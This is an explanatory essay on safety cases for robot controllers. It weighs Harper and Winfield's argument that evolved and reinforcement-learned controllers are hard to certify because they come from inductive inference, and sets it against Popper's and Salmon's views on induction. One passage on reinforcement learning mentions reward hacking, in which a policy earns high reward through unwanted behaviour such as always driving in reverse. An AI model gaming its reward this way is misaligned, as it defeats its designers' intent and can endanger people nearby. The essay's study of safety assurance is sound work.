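# Why safety cases discourage evolved and reinforcement-learned robot controllers: the inductive-versus-deductive argument

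## Safety cases and three ways of making a robot controller

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Robots that can hurt people usually need one before they enter service, and it has to cover the robot's controller, the part that turns sensor readings into actuator commands. Engineers can write a controller by hand, derive it from equations, or have a computer search for one by artificial evolution or reinforcement learning. In *A Methodology for Provably Stable Behaviour-based Intelligent Control* (2006), the roboticists Chris Harper and Alan Winfield classed machine learning and evolutionary computing as inductive inference, which draws general claims from observed cases that do not logically guarantee them. They held that the safety of the resulting controllers is difficult to argue. They preferred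 deductive design, in which an engineer derives the controller from a model of the machine and a statement of its goals. Whether they were right depends on what a safety case has to contain and what each method produces.

### What goes into a safety case

Safety cases grew out of accidents that made regulators reconsider their approach. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, lists the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail disaster among them. The companies involved had safety standards and knew about the dangers, but their designers and operators had failed to show that they had considered safety systematically. Under the older approach, an operator claimed safety by satisfying the regulator's prescriptive codes. European regulators now require developers and operators to make their own argument that their systems are safe.

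Suppose a hospital buys a wheeled robot, about as heavy as a loaded trolley, that carries supplies and drives itself back to a charging station when its battery runs low. The top claim of its safety case might be that the robot does not injure people while docking at speeds of up to one metre per second. The claim also specifies the operating conditions, which are this building, dry and level floors, and people on foot or in wheelchairs. Kelly uses the example of a house brick to show that nobody can argue that a thing is safe in every context, and *safety case* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, likewise defines a safety case in terms of a specific application and operating environment. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones, for instance that the sensors detect a leg at three metres and that the controller always commands braking in time, and explains why these together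 support the larger claim. Evidence such as brake tests, sensor trials and software analyses supports the smallest claims.

The argument is the ingredient that authors tend to neglect. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of real cases, observes that a company can have a document called "the safety case" that doesn't amount to one. He describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables but little explanation of how they bear on the safety objectives.

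One party writes a safety case and another judges it. Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), which apply to British military procurement, the contractor writes the case. Only an accountable person, someone with the authority to make safety decisions, can judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A safety committee reviews the work, and the Ministry may appoint an independent auditor. In civil industries, a regulator often judges the case. In certification, such an authority examines the analyses, design checks and tests, and decides whether the system will be safe within a known range of conditions and may enter service.

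A fixed list of tests would be simpler than a safety case. For example, a regulator might require the hospital robot to stop for a mannequin in twenty prescribed positions, having decided in advance that a robot that passes is safe enough. That may be reasonable for a familiar product whose ways of failing are well known. For a new kind of controller, twenty passes are no evidence that the robot will stop for a person standing between two of the positions, unless somebody can explain why the twenty represent the rest. The author of a safety case must give that explanation. The author must also look for counter-evidence, meaning evidence that could refute a safety claim, because the Ministry requires contractors to use methods capable of detecting it. The Ministry still ordinarily prefers tests to other evidence where they can show that a requirement holds.

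### Hazards, liveness and safety

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. One hazard for the docking robot is moving towards a person who is closer than its stopping distance. A robot that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At one metre per second, with braking of half a metre per second squared, that distance is one metre. The hazard exists even if the person then steps aside and nobody is harmed. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity.

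Factories have traditionally dealt with such states by keeping people out of the robot's reach, with mixed success. Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Safety in Engineered Systems*, recounts the first fatal robot accident in the United States, in which a robot pinned a die-cast operator against a safety pole in July 1984. A robot that shares a corridor with patients can't be fenced off from them, so safety depends much more on its controller.

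Harper and Winfield separate two properties that a controller should have. Liveness means that the system achieves its purpose, such as a robot reaching its charger from anywhere in the building. Safety means that the system never enters a hazardous state. Gleirscher, Foster and Nemouchi (2019) write both properties in temporal logic in *Evolution of Formal Model-based Assurance Cases for Autonomous Robots*. A liveness property has the form "p ⇒ ◇q", which means that if p holds, then q holds in at least one later state. A safety property has the form "p ⇒ □q", which means that if p holds, then q holds in all later states.

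Doing its job properly and being safe are separate properties of a robot, and neither implies the other. A docking robot that drives at the charger at full speed regardless of what is in the way will reach it, but will run people over. A robot that never leaves its parking place will never drive into anyone, but it won't dock either. Harper and Winfield therefore insist that demonstrating one property supports no claim about the other. The safety case for the hospital robot needs its own argument that the robot avoids hazards, however well it docks.

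### Evolving the controller

Evolutionary design begins with a population of random controllers and improves it by selection. Floreano and Mondada applied it to a task very like docking in *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot* (1996). Their robot, Khepera, was a two-wheeled disc 55 millimetres across. It ran in a small arena with a charging area under a lamp in one corner. Each candidate controller was a neural network with twelve inputs, five intermediate units and two outputs that set the wheel speeds. The network's layout was fixed, so each candidate could be fully described by a string of about a hundred numbers, which gave the connection strengths and unit thresholds.

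Each candidate drove the real robot in turn, and a fitness function scored it at each time step as V(1 − i), where V measured wheel speed and i the activity of the proximity sensor closest to an obstacle. Fast movement away from walls therefore scored well. The program then copied candidates in proportion to their scores, swapped sections between pairs of copies (crossover), added small random amounts to some of the numbers (mutation), and ran the new generation through the same trial.

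The formula does not include the charger. A full simulated battery lasted 50 time steps, but crossing the charging area fully recharged it, so a robot could live for up to 150 steps. Robots that recharged therefore had more time to collect points. After ten days, the evolved robots were returning to the charger periodically. Floreano and Mondada wanted complex behaviour that nobody had specified, but an assessor may object to it.

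A team evolving the hospital robot would add a term to the fitness function that lowers the score when the robot comes near people. At the end, the team could hand over the fitness function, the algorithm's settings, the scores of every generation, the winning string of numbers and the records of its trials. The team could also explain that it chose that string because it scored best among the candidates the program tried. It could not identify the part of the network that makes the robot brake for a person, or explain why that part always works, unless somebody studied the network afterwards and found out.

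### Training it by reinforcement

In reinforcement learning the controller is called a policy, and the designer specifies a reward, a number that the learning program receives after every action. A policy π assigns to each state a probability distribution over the available actions. The program searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A reinforcement learner typically adjusts one policy repeatedly, based on individual steps, whereas the evolutionary program compared candidates by their totals over a whole lifetime.

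Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, worked through an example that would fit the docking robot with little change. A simulated delivery vehicle with 48 range readings and two driven wheels had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or lingering in unsafe zones. The reward at each step was the progress made towards the goal, minus a small penalty for being in an unsafe zone and a penalty a hundred times larger for a collision. Their learning program used two neural networks. The "critic" estimated the future reward of an action in a given state, and the "actor" chose the actions and shifted towards those with higher estimates. They planned to start with 500 training runs, with everything in a new random place each time.

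The requirements were modest: reach the goal with energy to spare in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than about 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in no more than 10% of missions. Imrie and colleagues listed all three as safety requirements, although reaching the goal is a liveness requirement. In the developers' own tests, the vehicle reached the goal in 60.2% of missions and collided in 7.56%. A separate verification exercise gave similar results in 500 random trials. In another 250 trials, which started the vehicle close to the obstacle, it reached the goal only 57.6% of the time and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, failing two of the requirements. Imrie and colleagues advised going back to the planning stage. They were only illustrating a method, and no hospital would accept collision rates like these, but the exercise shows that such a project produces evidence in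 the form of frequencies, measured under conditions that somebody thought to test.

Their method produces a lot of documentation, including a training plan, two separate test plans, a development log that records the reward function, test and verification results, and a log of erroneous behaviour in the finished system. It adapts AMLAS, a general procedure for assuring machine-learned components that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021). AMLAS produces 34 pieces of safety evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned component of an emergency braking system.

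These documents record what the developers wanted, how they trained the policy and how it behaved when they watched it, but they don't link a requirement to the particular numbers in the network. A reward is a poor substitute for that link, because a policy can earn a high reward through behaviour that nobody wanted, a failure known as reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its load. The Ministry of Defence expects contractors to trace each safety requirement through the design, but it concedes that this may be impossible where the software contains machine learning and asks for alternative arguments in such cases.

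### Deriving it from equations of motion

In deductive design, the engineer starts from the physics of the robot. Let x be the robot's distance from the charger along the line of approach, and let u be the commanded speed towards the charger. Suppose for now that the controller sets the speed directly, so that dx/dt = −u. The engineer picks a measure of distance from the goal, such as V = x², and looks for a command that makes V fall everywhere. Choosing u = kx, where k is any positive constant, gives dV/dt = −2kx², which is negative everywhere except at the charger, so the robot closes in on the charger from any starting distance. V is a Lyapunov function, meaning that it falls along every path of the system and so proves that the system settles at its goal. The engineer gets both the control law and the proof that it works from the same calculation.

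That calculation includes no people, so it establishes only liveness. The engineer needs a second calculation for safety. Suppose that a person stands still at distance d. While the robot brakes, d shrinks at the rate v, and so does the robot's remaining stopping distance, v²/2a. A robot that begins to brake while d is larger than v²/2a therefore keeps its margin until it stops, and never enters the hazardous state. Adding this rule invalidates the liveness proof, since a person who never moves can now keep the robot from its charger forever. To restore the proof, the engineer has to assume, and state in writing, that the way eventually clears.

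Real derivations are harder. Motors exert forces and do not set speeds directly, so Harper and Winfield had to extend Lyapunov's theorems. Their procedure selects an action at each point of a grid laid over the region around the goal. They concede that the step from the grid points to the whole region is itself inductive, and that the procedure so far yields liveness but not safety. Gleirscher and colleagues did prove safety guarantees for a model of a mobile ground robot with emergency braking, using Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

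Here the engineer can hand over a model of the robot, a list of assumptions about its surroundings, a set of guarantees, and proofs that connect them. An assessor who doubts that the robot always brakes in time can follow the proof back and dispute the assumptions, which may well be wrong. Gleirscher and colleagues warn that verification can fail to deliver a safe system because the model omits an essential detail. For example, the hospital robot would not brake at the assumed rate a on a wet floor.

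### Frozen controllers and controllers that go on learning

Floreano and Mondada kept each network's connection strengths fixed while it drove the robot. If a designer installs the best of those networks, the controller is frozen, so the version in service is the one that was tested. Reinforcement learning can also produce a frozen controller, if the developers switch off the updates after training. Alternatively, learning can continue on the ward, and the policy then changes as the robot meets new corridors and obstacles. Imrie and colleagues mention an intermediate arrangement, in which developers train the policy further on the physical vehicle to make up for differences between the simulator and reality, and may then freeze it.

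The distinction matters because test results apply only to the version tested. The Ministry of Defence requires contractors to record the exact build of every system they deliver, assess how each change affects safety, and revise the safety case to keep it valid. Ten hospital robots that kept learning would end up with ten different controllers, each changing between reviews. Someone would have to show that no update could undermine the safety case, or that another component keeps the robot within safe limits whatever the policy does.

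Freezing the controller removes that difficulty but doesn't answer Harper and Winfield's objection, which is about how the controller was produced. If a frozen network has docked ten thousand times without touching anyone, there are ten thousand observations of its behavior but no derivation of what it will do next. The person who has to approve the hospital robot will want to know what it will do on the next approach, with a patient standing somewhere new.

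## The argument for deductive design, premise by premise

The argument against learned controllers grew out of a complaint about all software. In *A behaviour-based approach to the design of safety-critical systems*, Harper and Winfield (1994) argued that testing could not demonstrate the reliability of a safety-critical program, because the tests would have to run for far more than a billion hours. Traditional methods for analysing hardware did not help either, because they mostly assess how often parts fail at random, whereas a program that gives a wrong output on working hardware does so because of a design error. They proposed borrowing decision trees and behaviour-based architectures from artificial intelligence, in the hope that an assessor could then judge the software's safety directly.

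A behaviour-based controller consists of modules that each perform a whole task, such as avoiding objects. Each module connects sensor readings to motor commands without first building a general model of the surroundings. In the subsumption architecture, a version that the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed in the 1980s, the modules run side by side and a higher-priority module can override a lower-priority one. On the hospital robot, a docking module might drive towards the charger until a module for avoiding people takes control of the wheels. Harper and Winfield liked this arrangement because an analyst can trace a wrong motor command back to the module that issued it.

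### The mailing-list debate of 2000

Harper began a part-time doctorate on the subject in 1994. In the autumn of 2000, members of the University of York's Safety Critical Systems Mailing List spent several days debating "intelligent systems". Ken Frith opened the thread by saying that the idea of applying formal proofs to such systems left him cold. He asked how anyone could give assurance for something that changes itself as it learns. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher, described riding in a car at a demonstration of an automated highway in the United States. On a straight, empty road, the car suddenly turned left and the safety driver had to grab the wheel. He explained that a shadow, perhaps four inches wide, had confused the vision system. Leveson sat on the committee that later recommended ending the programme.

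Harper responded with a position paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* (2000). He was writing for people who were planning systems ten or more years from service, and he wanted their prototypes kept well away from the public. To engineers who had to put AI into a product there and then, he repeated the advice of Frith and other contributors:

- Consider redesigning the system without the AI component.
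- If the customer won't accept that, isolate the component or interlock it with conventional ones, guided by an ordinary hazard analysis.
- If no reasonable interlock is possible, withdraw from the project, and cite the profession's codes of practice if the customer sues for breach of contract.

Peter Ladkin, who suggested the legal defence, read the British Computer Society's code as requiring engineers to tell a client when a request is beyond the state of the art. For the hospital robot, isolation might mean wiring a laser scanner to the brakes so that the robot stops near a person whatever its controller commands. The advice applied to all AI, including expert systems whose rules an engineer had written by hand.

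The paper doesn't contain the argument about induction, and part of it supports the opposite view. Harper observed that formal methods can prove that a program matches its specification, but not that the specified behaviour will be safe in the world. Showing that it will be safe requires a theory of how the machine and its surroundings interact, and such theories rest on observation. Following Popper, he held that nobody can prove these theories absolutely and that nobody needs to, since airliners fly safely on control laws based on Newton's mechanics, which physicists have superseded. He asked the safety community to discuss how much attempted refutation a theory of behaviour should survive before engineers rely on it. An advocate of evolved controllers could fairly ask why engineers shouldn't accept a controller on the same basis.

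### The five premises

Within months Harper was drawing a firmer line. On his project page, *Dr. Chris Harper*, which dates from around the start of 2001, he wrote that safety-critical systems will require deductive design "rather than relying purely on" machine learning or evolutionary computing. The word "purely" leaves room for some learning. The full reasoning came in his doctoral thesis, *A Rational Methodology for Designing Behaviour Based Systems for Safety Related Applications* (2004), and Harper and Winfield gave a shorter version in their journal paper of 2006. Applied to the two kinds of learned controller, it runs as follows:

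1. A safety-critical robot needs a safety case before it enters service.
2. Evolved and reinforcement-learned controllers are products of inductive inference.
3. Such controllers can therefore be assured only by statistical testing, and the amount needed is impractical (the testing objection).
4. Inductive inference is not conclusive, so it gives designers no conclusive reason for any general statement about the controller (the reasoning objection).
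5. Deductive design is available and escapes both objections.

The conclusion is that engineers should derive the controllers of safety-critical robots from a model. The two objections are independent, so a critic has to answer both. A practical way to run a billion hours of trials, for example, would leave the reasoning objection unanswered.

**The first premise is the need for a safety case**, which both the thesis and the 2006 paper state in terms of certification. It is the least controversial of the five, though in 2000 Harper questioned whether the existing rules suited autonomous machines. The guidance for large aircraft set a permitted failure rate for their systems on the unstated assumption that a pilot handles everything between the aircraft and its surroundings, so the systems only have to transmit the pilot's commands faithfully. An autonomous controller also does the pilot's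 job, and Harper thought it an open question whether anybody could show that it met the same failure rate.

**Premise 2: learning as induction.** Harper asserts in the abstract of his thesis that most contemporary methods for developing behaviour-based systems rely on "inductive techniques", but he names none there. Harper and Winfield name two in 2006, genetic algorithms and learning classifier systems. Genetic algorithms produced Floreano and Mondada's homing robot. A learning classifier system keeps a set of if-then rules, strengthens the ones that lead to reward, and typically breeds new rules from the strong ones.

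Neither the 2006 paper nor the thesis abstract mentions reinforcement learning by name, and nor does the project page. Extending the argument to it takes only a small step, because learning classifier systems also learn from reward and because Harper and Winfield go on to speak of machine learning in general. Other authors later took up the subject explicitly, among them Bragg and Habli, in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*

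Calling any of these methods "inference" requires some interpretation, since a learning program produces a controller, not a statement. The natural reading is that the developers make the inference when they rely on the controller. After watching the hospital robot brake for people in thousands of trials, they conclude that it will brake for anyone it meets in the building.

**Premise 3: the testing objection.** Harper argues in the thesis that because inductive development is empirical, statistical testing is "the only plausible assurance method". The 2006 paper doesn't repeat this argument. Harper and Winfield had made the same complaint about testing in 1994, but about software in general, so the amount of testing required can't distinguish learned controllers. A hand-written program would need just as many hours of testing if the assessor had no other evidence. The difference must lie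 in that other evidence, such as the reasons for each design decision, which a programmer can supply but a learning program can't.

The argument therefore depends largely on the word "only", which is open to challenge. Harper infers how a controller can be assessed from how it was produced. But a finished neural network is a mathematical function, whatever process produced it, and an analyst might be able to prove something about that function. If so, the testing objection fails even though the controller is still a product of induction.

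**Premise 4: the reasoning objection.** Both texts state this premise, in slightly different words. The thesis abstract calls induction "not logically conclusive", which limits designers' ability to make rational statements about the system and so compromises the quality of certification. The 2006 paper calls it "not logically sound" and describes the safety properties of the resulting systems as "difficult to argue". These are matters of degree, and Harper and Winfield don't call such an argument impossible. Their wording allows for a designer who has good but inconclusive reasons to believe that a learned controller is safe. Their texts don't settle whether a safety case can be built on such reasons.

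**Premise 5: the deductive alternative.** Harper makes the strongest claim in these texts in the thesis abstract, arguing that building systems from a basic theory of design is "the only way for an objective safety certification to be achieved". Harper and Winfield (2006) make a milder claim. They call machine learning and evolutionary computing important research topics but "not absolutely necessary to intelligent control", so a designer can avoid the pitfalls of induction by not using them.

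Their example of managing without learning comes from Jonathan Connell, who developed the variety of subsumption architecture that they adopted. He built a robot that wandered around an office, picked up empty drink cans and carried them to its home base. By Harper's account, it avoided people who came and went at random, and nobody had simplified the office for it. This is fair evidence that a robot can cope with a busy room without having learned to, but weak evidence about safety, because Connell demonstrated only that the robot worked. The example also shows how much the argument depends on the task. Engineers give up little by refusing to evolve a controller if they can derive one that does the job. Otherwise, the premise offers them only the advice from 2000 to leave the component out or abandon the project.

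They could derive only modest results in 2006. Harper's thesis applied the method to a simulated inverted pendulum and a simulated aircraft. In the journal paper, the controller had to bring an aircraft into straight and level flight at a constant 67 metres per second, in a simulation whose actuators responded instantly. They conceded that the controller might not keep its proven properties on a real aircraft. The abstract of *Designing intelligent control systems for safety critical applications*, a conference paper from the same year, describes a methodology that proves "system safety properties", but the grid procedure in the journal paper still had its inductive step and proved only liveness. Their own deductive design was therefore still partly open to the reasoning objection they were raising.

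The two 2006 papers also give simplicity as a practical reason for the method. Each module is a table that assigns an action to every state it must handle, and it needs no memory. Engineers could build it from basic logic circuits, which can fail in fewer ways than a microprocessor. That simplicity would help an assessor, but it does not depend on deduction, since a table filled in by an evolutionary program would run on the same circuits.

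A further limit on premise 5 comes from Harper's own position paper. In September 1993, an Airbus A320 overran the end of the runway at Warsaw in severe weather. According to Harper, air traffic control had misinformed the pilots about the wind, and the aircraft touched down too fast and banked to one side. Its wings were still producing lift, so its weight did not settle evenly on the wheels. The braking system was designed not to engage until it had, so the aircraft travelled much of the runway without braking. Harper thinks the design was correct, since braking on unevenly loaded wheels can throw an aircraft off the side of the runway, though others might call it a flaw. If he is right, a controller can make the correct decision at every moment and still end up in an accident because its surroundings disturb it more than the design allowed for, and a proof about its decisions would not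 have prevented the overrun.

### Winfield's restatement

Ten years after the journal paper, Winfield described the problem differently in *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance*, his written evidence to a parliamentary inquiry by the Science and Technology Committee in May 2016. He wrote that AI systems are "generally regarded as impossible to verify for safety critical applications", and gave two reasons. The first is that the usual verification methods assume a system's behaviour will never change, whereas learning changes it and so invalidates the earlier verification. The second is the "black box problem", which is that examining a trained neural network's internal structure does not reveal why it makes a particular decision.

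He repeated both points for a general audience in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017), an essay on the safety of everyday automated systems. He explained that aircraft autopilots don't learn, for good reason. But he was more hopeful than the phrase "impossible to verify" suggests, and called the assurance of learning systems "hard but not intractable". He wrote that the black box problem might be intractable for neural networks, but that developers could avoid it by choosing other kinds of AI. He wanted the law to keep driverless cars off the road until they had certified autopilots, which would require standards that did not yet exist.

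This version omits induction, and its new objections apply to different controllers. The objection about changing behaviour, which Frith raised as a question in 2000, applies only to controllers that keep learning in service. The black box objection applies to neural networks, including those trained only on simulated examples and then frozen. Neither of Winfield's later objections applies to a frozen learning classifier system, because its if-then rules do not change and anyone can read them. But learning classifier systems are one of the two techniques that he and Harper singled out in 2006, and their objection about reasoning still applies to a frozen one.

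Nothing in these later writings withdraws the earlier argument. Winfield continued to work on evolution in the laboratory. His slides from December 2015 (Winfield, 2015) cite a paper he co-wrote on evolving controllers for robot swarms, which is consistent with his having called evolutionary computing an important research topic. The slides also show an architecture in which a separate internal model predicts the consequences of each possible next action and moderates the controller's choice. This architecture resembles the advice of 2000 to put something between the AI and the motors, and it doesn't obviously depend on how the controller was developed.

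According to his university page, *Dr Chris Harper*, Harper later worked with an international committee on ISO 13482, a safety standard for mobile service robots, from 2007 to 2014. Since 2019 he has developed safety testing methods at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, including simulations that automatically check whether a robot has broken a safety rule. His thesis objected to relying on tests alone, so this work doesn't necessarily mean he has changed his mind. He doesn't mention on that page whether he still thinks deductive design is the only way to objective certification.

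## Induction, deduction and what Popper rejected

Harper's reasoning objection depends on what makes an argument conclusive. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, and deductive inference uses only valid arguments. A valid argument is sound if its premises are true. For example, it is valid to argue that every robot in the hospital's fleet can brake at half a metre per second squared, that this robot belongs to the fleet, and that it can therefore brake at that rate. If worn brakes prevent one robot in the fleet from braking at that rate, the first premise is false, so the argument is unsound and its conclusion may be false.

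The conclusion of an inductive argument goes beyond its premises, so it can be false even when the premises are true. This makes the argument invalid, and an invalid argument can't be sound, so Harper and Winfield were right to call inductive inference "not logically sound". But the same is true of almost every argument from evidence in medicine, physics or engineering, including the argument that the brakes will work tomorrow because they worked today. An assessor who reads that an argument is "not logically sound" learns that its conclusion could be false, but not how likely that is.

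### Four meanings of "inductive"

Engineers use the word in at least four ways, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Philosophers use "induction" to mean inference that goes beyond the evidence. According to *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, by the philosopher of science John Norton, older writers usually meant simple enumeration, in which someone observes many A's that are B's and concludes that all A's are B's. Francis Bacon complained in 1620 that one contrary instance can overturn such a conclusion. Philosophers now also count other inferences as induction, such as accepting the hypothesis that best explains the facts. If a fleet manager finds a puddle and a skid mark beside a dented trolley and concludes that the robot slid on the wet floor, that is induction in this wider sense.

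In machine learning, an "inductive" program acquires rules from examples. *Machine-learned rule-based control*, a book chapter on controllers for physical systems, contrasts this with traditional control theory, in which engineers build a mathematical model and work out the controller from it. The chapter calls the traditional approach "clearly deductive" and presents learning as promising where a system may be too complex or too poorly understood for anyone to model. Harper's deductive alternative may be unavailable in those same cases.

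Safety engineers use "inductive" and "deductive" to describe the direction of an analysis. They call a failure modes and effects analysis inductive because it starts from a fault, such as a range sensor stuck at three metres, and works forward to its consequences. They call a fault tree deductive because it starts from the hazard and works back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The labels don't indicate whether the reasoning is valid. An analysis called inductive may show with certainty, given the circuit diagram, that a stuck sensor makes the robot miss a person. Harper and Winfield did not object to failure analysis.

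Mathematical induction is deductive despite its name. Suppose a robot's controller issues a command twenty times a second. An engineer proves that the robot starts with enough room to stop. She also proves that if it has enough room at one command, it will still have enough at the next. It follows that the robot has enough room to stop at every command, however long it runs. Proofs that a system never enters a hazardous state often take this form.

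Harper and Winfield (2006) shift between two of these meanings. They begin with genetic algorithms and learning classifier systems, which are inductive in the machine-learning sense, and end by warning against building a safety argument on "inductive logic", which is inductive in the philosophers' sense. But a designer can find a controller by learning and then argue for its safety in some other way. Harper and Winfield therefore need the further premise that the search and the trials supply all the available reasons for trusting the controller.

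### Hume's circle and Popper's way out

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that nobody can justify induction without circular reasoning. Every inference from past cases to future ones assumes that the future will resemble the past. The obvious reason to believe this is that the future has always resembled the past, but that reason is itself an inference from past to future. An assessor who trusts the hospital robot because its trials went well, and trusts trials because they have been a good guide before, makes the same circular argument.

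Norton recounts that Bertrand Russell revived the problem of induction in 1912, and that Hans Reichenbach recommended induction while accepting that he could not show that it works. Reichenbach reasoned that if any statements about the future are possible, induction will find them. Norton calls this "an act of desperation".

Karl Popper concluded that science must do without induction. His book appeared in Vienna in the autumn of 1934, and he later helped translate it into English as *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. *The Problem of Induction* (1959), an extract from the English edition, argues that no number of observed white swans justifies the conclusion that all swans are white. A principle of induction that justified such conclusions would itself be a universal statement about the world. If people know it from experience, they need a second principle to justify the first, and a third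 to justify the second. Popper thought that claiming only that the conclusion is probable did not help, because a principle that assigns probabilities to theories needs justifying in the same way.

Popper proposed that scientists guess a theory and then try to refute it. They combine the theory with statements they already accept, deduce a prediction, and compare it with what happens. Suppose the theory is that the docking robot always stops before touching a person standing still at least two metres away. This theory and the fact that a mannequin stands two metres ahead together imply that the robot will stop before touching the mannequin. If the robot hits it, and nobody made a mistake setting up the test, it follows deductively that the theory is false. If the robot stops, nothing follows about whether the theory is true.

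A theory is corroborated when it survives severe tests, which are tests it would probably fail if it were false. Developers may therefore learn more from a trial with a mannequin half hidden behind a linen trolley than from a thousand further trials in an empty corridor. Popper insists that corroboration doesn't make a theory true or even probable. In his chapter on the subject, he advises asking which tests a hypothesis has withstood instead of trying to measure its probability.

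Popper goes much further than Harper's reasoning objection, which is that induction provides no conclusive reasons for a general statement. Popper denies that observations provide even inconclusive reasons. An engineer who fully accepted Popper's view could not say that a well-tested model of motors and floors is probably accurate. Deductive design starts from such models, so Popper's view is an awkward basis for defending it.

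### Salmon's objection

The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that Popper had left out the reason people want predictions. *Rational Prediction* (Salmon, 1981) begins with a physicist on an aircraft who asks a boy what his helium balloon will do when the plane accelerates. The boy thinks it will move back. The physicist bets a flight attendant that it will move forward, and wins. People make predictions to satisfy curiosity, to test theories, and to decide what to do. Salmon's objection concerns predictions used to decide what to do.

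Any set of observations typically leaves infinitely many general statements unrefuted. If no trial of a robot included a person pushing a drip stand, the statements "the robot brakes for everybody" and "the robot brakes for everybody except people pushing drip stands" have survived the same trials. The developers can add a trial with a drip stand, but other alternatives always remain, and no trial today can refute the statement that the robot will stop braking for people next March. Popper says that corroboration is only a report on past performance and cannot predict future performance. Salmon asks how it can then be rational to rely on a theory's corroboration when choosing it to make predictions.

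Popper's ally John Watkins replied that someone who has to act, when the practical stakes are equal, should choose the better corroborated hypothesis because he "has nothing else to go on". Salmon answered that the person could toss a coin or choose the hypothesis that comes first alphabetically. Watkins must mean that there is no other *rational* basis for the choice, but that assumes corroboration is a rational basis, which is the point in dispute.

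Popper answered that nobody should rely on any theory, since none has been shown to be true, but that it is rational to prefer the best tested one, because nothing is more rational than critical discussion. Salmon points out that a believer in fortune cookies could defend them in the same way. If Hume's sceptic is right, no method of prediction is more rational than any other, so nothing is more rational than the cookies. Popper also argued that a practical proposal that ignores the best tested theories will collapse under criticism. But that criticism would use the same theories, so Salmon's question comes up again. Salmon suspects that Popper was relying on his belief that the world is regular, which is close to the assumption Hume questioned.

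*Criticism of Salmon on Popper* (2010), a blog post written from Popper's side, rejects that suspicion. It argues that belief in a regular world is itself a conjecture, which we should keep only as long as it withstands criticism, and that even if regularities exist, a particular set of observations may not reveal them. It considers a prediction rational if the method used to make it has so far withstood criticism and is easy to criticise if it goes wrong. This is good advice for engineers, since a hospital can correct mistakes sooner if it logs every near miss and can withdraw its robots within the hour. But it doesn't explain why a method that has withstood criticism so far should keep working.

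The dispute matters to safety cases because they contain claims about future operation. Popper's answer is also weak here because it only ranks the options by how well they have been tested. The best tested of three controllers may still be too dangerous for a hospital corridor, and the assessor can refuse all three. To approve one, she has to judge that it is safe enough, not just that it is the best tested.

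Norton agrees with Salmon on the main point and thinks Popper's greatest failing was to misdescribe what successful science does. When sceptics attacked evolutionary theory and climate science, the US National Academy of Sciences and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published careful defences of the reasoning behind them, and Norton finds sustained use of induction in both defences. If he is right, an inductive argument can be good enough to act on, and anyone making the reasoning objection has to show what is wrong with learned controllers in particular.

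### Whether an evolutionary program makes inferences

Popper would have objected to Harper and Winfield's second premise, that learned controllers are products of inductive inference. He separates how people get an idea from how they test it, and leaves the first question to psychology because he holds that there is no logical method of having new ideas. In an essay on Hume, Salmon similarly distinguishes describing how people arrive at beliefs from asking whether those beliefs amount to knowledge. On this view, a controller's standing does not depend on whether it came from an equation, a random number generator or a dream.

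Evolutionary search also looks a lot like Popper's account of science. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he compared the growth of knowledge to natural selection, with hypotheses competing to survive. The program that produced Floreano and Mondada's homing robot generated variants at random, tested them and favoured those that did well, without inferring anything from a list of observed cases. A Popperian could call each new string of numbers a conjecture and each trial an attempt at refutation.

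The comparison has limits. Each trial gave one of their controllers a score rather than refuting it, and the program copied controllers in proportion to their scores, so a mediocre one could still leave copies. The program also did not look for situations likely to defeat a promising candidate, as a severe tester would. Reinforcement learning fits the description less well. The "critic" network that Imrie and colleagues used estimated future rewards in situations the vehicle had not met from the rewards it had received in others. This resembles induction much more closely than random mutation does.

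A defender of Harper can concede all this about evolution and still object to the inference the developers make when they rely on the controller. The developers' only support for the claim that it will brake for anyone it meets is a finite number of trials, and calling this support corroboration instead of induction does not add to it.

A controller's record in the search is weak evidence that it is reliable, because the program chose it for that record. Suppose that a thousand controllers each fail in 1% of approaches, and that the program tests each one on a hundred approaches. Each controller has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing without a failure, or about 36.6%, so around 366 of them will have perfect records. The program will pick one of those, and its perfect record will understate its 1% failure rate.

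The defender can also point out that scientific theories usually come with an explanation, which helps scientists choose severe tests. The physicist on the aircraft knew that helium is lighter than air, so he could tell that a balloon would be a hard case for the theory that loose objects move back. An evolved controller comes without an explanation, so its testers have to guess whether to worry about drip stands, glass doors or low winter sun. This seems a better argument than the premise that evolution is induction, and it doesn't depend on any view about Hume. It does assume that nobody has explained the controller after the search finished.

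### Natural science and design science

In his 2000 position paper, Harper divided the knowledge behind a system into two parts. He used "design science" for the methods of writing a specification and turning it into a working implementation, and "natural science" for theories that explain and predict events in the world, whatever technology the engineer uses. For the hospital robot, design science covers the claim that the program correctly implements the rule "brake when d is less than v²/2a". The claim that a robot following this rule won't run anybody over depends on floors, brakes and people, so it belongs to natural science.

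He thought the safety community had spent too much effort on design science. His example was a paper by Leveson and colleagues on specifying a collision-avoidance system for airliners. By his count, it had about twenty pages on the notation and about five on how aircraft avoid each other, though he admitted that counting pages is a crude measure.

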